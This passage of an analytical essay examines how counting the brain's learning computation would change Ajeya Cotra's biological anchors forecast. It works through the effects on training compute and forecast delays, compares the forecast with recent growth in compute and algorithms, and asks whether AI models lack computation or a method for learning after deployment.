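If F should include the compute the brain uses for learning, training compute could rise by a much larger factor than F. Cotra assumes that parameters increase with F, at about one parameter for every 30 FLOP/s, and that more parameters need more data. Training compute then grows as F × F^0.8, or F^1.8. Doubling F multiplies training compute by 3.5, a tenfold rise multiplies it by 63, and a thousandfold rise multiplies it by about 250,000. Cotra rounds the effect of a tenfold rise to two orders of magnitude.

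However, this result depends on parameters growing in step with F, which is doubtful when the extra computation is used for learning, because more calculation at each synapse doesn't add synapses. Cotra's ratio comes from existing networks, and she notes that an architecture could in principle do a lot of computation with very few parameters. She also assumes that a model uses each parameter only 0.1 to 10 times a second, partly because that is how often synapses receive spikes. If a synapse's chemistry needs 1,000 FLOP/s whether or not a spike arrives, the number of parameters could stay the same while F rises. Training compute would then rise only in proportion to F, by 100 times instead of 4,000 for a brain at 1e17 FLOP/s.

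The genome anchor uses the same F but fixes the number of parameters at 7.5e8, so a tenfold rise in F multiplies training compute by ten. It also assumes that training has to produce an efficient learner, so there is a stronger case for including the compute the brain uses for learning.

The evolution anchor hardly depends on the human brain. Cotra multiplies 1e16 seconds of evolution by 1e21 animals performing about 1e4 FLOP/s each, the level she assumes for a nematode worm. Human brains have existed for too little of that time to matter much. If plasticity meant that every animal's synapses required ten times as much computation, the total would rise tenfold, but if this were true only of large brains, the total would barely change.

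### From factors to years

A higher requirement delays the forecast by the time it takes available compute to catch up:

delay in years = log₁₀(increase in training compute) ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

The growth rate comes from figures by the research group Epoch, cited in the blogger Scott Alexander's 2026 review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. Training compute has been growing 3.6 times a year, and better algorithms have made each FLOP about 3 times as effective each year. The table uses the combined rate of 10.7 times a year, slightly more than one order of magnitude. Its last two columns assume that the extra compute for learning belongs in F and that parameters grow with it.

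| Rise in brain FLOP/s | Lifetime total before Cotra's adjustments | Delay, lifetime anchor | Rise in training compute, neural network anchors | Delay, neural network anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2e24 FLOP | 0.3 years | 3.5 times | 0.5 years |
| 10 times | 1e25 FLOP | 1 year | 63 times | 1.7 years |
| 100 times | 1e26 FLOP | 1.9 years | 4,000 times | 3.5 years |
| 1,000 times | 1e27 FLOP | 2.9 years | 250,000 times | 5.2 years |

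The delays are short because growth has been fast. Without algorithmic progress, they would be nearly twice as long, and the worst case in the table would reach almost ten years. Cotra expected slower growth than Epoch found. According to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), she assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, that training efficiency would double every two to three years, and that spending would double every two years after 2025. At that rate, about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, every delay in the table would be about 2.6 times longer.

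Training compute can't grow at its recent rate indefinitely, because companies can't keep increasing their spending faster than the economy grows. Cotra caps spending on the largest training run at 1% of GDP. Once spending reaches that cap, training compute grows by about 0.25 orders of magnitude a year under her other assumptions. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the compute required adds four years to the forecast, and the 250,000-fold increase adds about 21. A higher estimate for learning therefore delays the forecast much more if transformative AI is still out of reach when spending hits the cap.

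A test in Alexander's 2022 explainer gives some sense of scale. He cut the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP, which has the same effect as a tenfold higher requirement once spending hits the limit. He also slowed economic growth and the fall in hardware prices, sped up algorithmic progress, and gave the lifetime anchor a 20% weight. Together, these changes moved the median from 2052 to about 2065.

Another of Cotra's inputs is uncertain enough to cancel a large learning overhead. She judges that the model would need ten times the brain's FLOP/s, while Marius Hobbhahn's best guess in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* is about a third of the brain's FLOP/s. Someone who switched from Cotra's factor to his could multiply their estimate of the brain's FLOP/s by 30 and still get the same F.

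### How the forecast has fared

In his Astral Codex Ten review, Alexander writes that Cotra came close on spending and the price of compute, and that she was right to expect AI to improve largely through bigger training runs. But he no longer thinks a median in the 2050s is plausible, and he attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress. Cotra in effect assumed about 30% a year, while Epoch's figure is 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of how much less compute newer image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had researched least.

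The anchors mattered less. According to Alexander, dropping the five anchors other than the medium-horizon one barely changes the forecast. He also reports that John Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model and got a date of 2030 for AGI, meaning AI that can match people in every area.

Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, to grow 3.6 times a year, but it actually grew 10.7 times a year. Over six years, that gap compounds to a factor of about 700. The error in the growth rate has thus shifted the forecast since 2020 nearly as much as a thousandfold error in the lifetime anchor would have, but in the opposite direction. Unlike an error in the brain's FLOP/s, the growth error also gets bigger every year.

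Crox's date of 2030 isn't evidence that Carlsmith's figure for the brain is right, though. Alexander likes the date because it matches what people now expect, which is different from a prediction coming true. Also, at the current pace, making Carlsmith's figure ten times higher would move the date by only a year or two.

### What the largest training runs have passed

Training runs had passed the unadjusted lifetime figure by 2022. Google's language model PaLM, released that year, took about 2.5e24 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs about 1e24 FLOP in 32 years. If the largest runs have grown by a factor of 3.6 each year since PaLM, they should be close to 1e27 FLOP by late 2026. That would match the computation over the same 32 years of a brain that needs 1e18 FLOP/s, a thousand times Carlsmith's best guess.

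Cotra's medians are a harder test, because they include her allowance for the inefficiency of artificial networks. They also assume 2020 algorithms, so a fair comparison has to adjust today's runs for the progress since then. If algorithms have become three times more efficient each year, each FLOP now does close to a thousand times as much, and a run of 1e27 FLOP is equivalent to almost 1e30 FLOP in 2020. That is well above the lifetime anchor's median of 1e28, and still above it if a tenfold learning overhead raises it to at most 1e29. An overhead of 100 would raise the median to about the level of today's largest runs. An overhead of 1,000 would raise it to 1e31, about the same as the short-horizon anchor's median, which the largest runs would reach in a little over a year at the current pace.

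A training run can reach the brain's total by giving a much smaller network far more experience, so passing one of these marks doesn't mean that a model has done what a child's brain does. GPT-3 was trained with about 1e23 FLOP on 100 lifetimes' worth of text. That is around 1e12 FLOP for each second a person would take to read the text, a thousandth of Carlsmith's figure for the brain.

A training run that passes one of Cotra's medians wouldn't settle how much computation the brain uses to learn, either. Her distributions are so wide that a run could go well past the median and still fall short on her own assumptions. If runs keep growing without producing transformative AI, the cause could be that learning in the brain takes a lot of computation, but it could equally be that artificial networks use compute inefficiently or that a human lifetime was the wrong comparison. If transformative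 AI arrives soon, that would show that AI developers didn't need a computationally demanding learning rule, though the brain might still use one.

### Missing computation or a missing method

People usually still remember what they learned at work days later, whereas a deployed language model usually has fixed weights and keeps new information only in its context window or in notes it can look up. This could mean that AI systems lack a large amount of computation that the brain devotes to learning, or that nobody has found the right way to make them learn after deployment.

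In 2020 models hadn't clearly shown that they could pick up new skills quickly. Cotra leaned towards a shortage of computation as the explanation, and thought it plausible that the models were simply too small. She supposed that a network might need to be at least a tenth the size of a mouse brain to learn new video games as well as a person does, and estimated that training one would cost about $200 million. At the 2020 price of roughly 1e17 FLOP per dollar, that is 2e25 FLOP. The largest runs should now be dozens of times bigger, so a shortage of computation is now a weaker explanation for any skill that models of that size still can't learn quickly.

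Her example concerns learning a skill quickly, but keeping the skill is a separate problem. The computation needed for lasting learning seems manageable, since a step of gradient descent takes only about three times as much computation as running the network on the same data. However, new learning tends to overwrite old learning. The complex synapses that Kaplanis and colleagues tested reduced this forgetting while at most doubling the run time. This suggests that a better method is needed more than extra computation, although a result from two simple games may not carry over to large models.

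The two explanations can also both be true, because the missing method might take a lot of compute. If lasting learning needs something like a synapse's full chemistry, with thousands of FLOPs for every spike, researchers would have to find the method, and the model would then need that extra compute whenever it learned on the job. That compute would belong in F in Cotra's formula.
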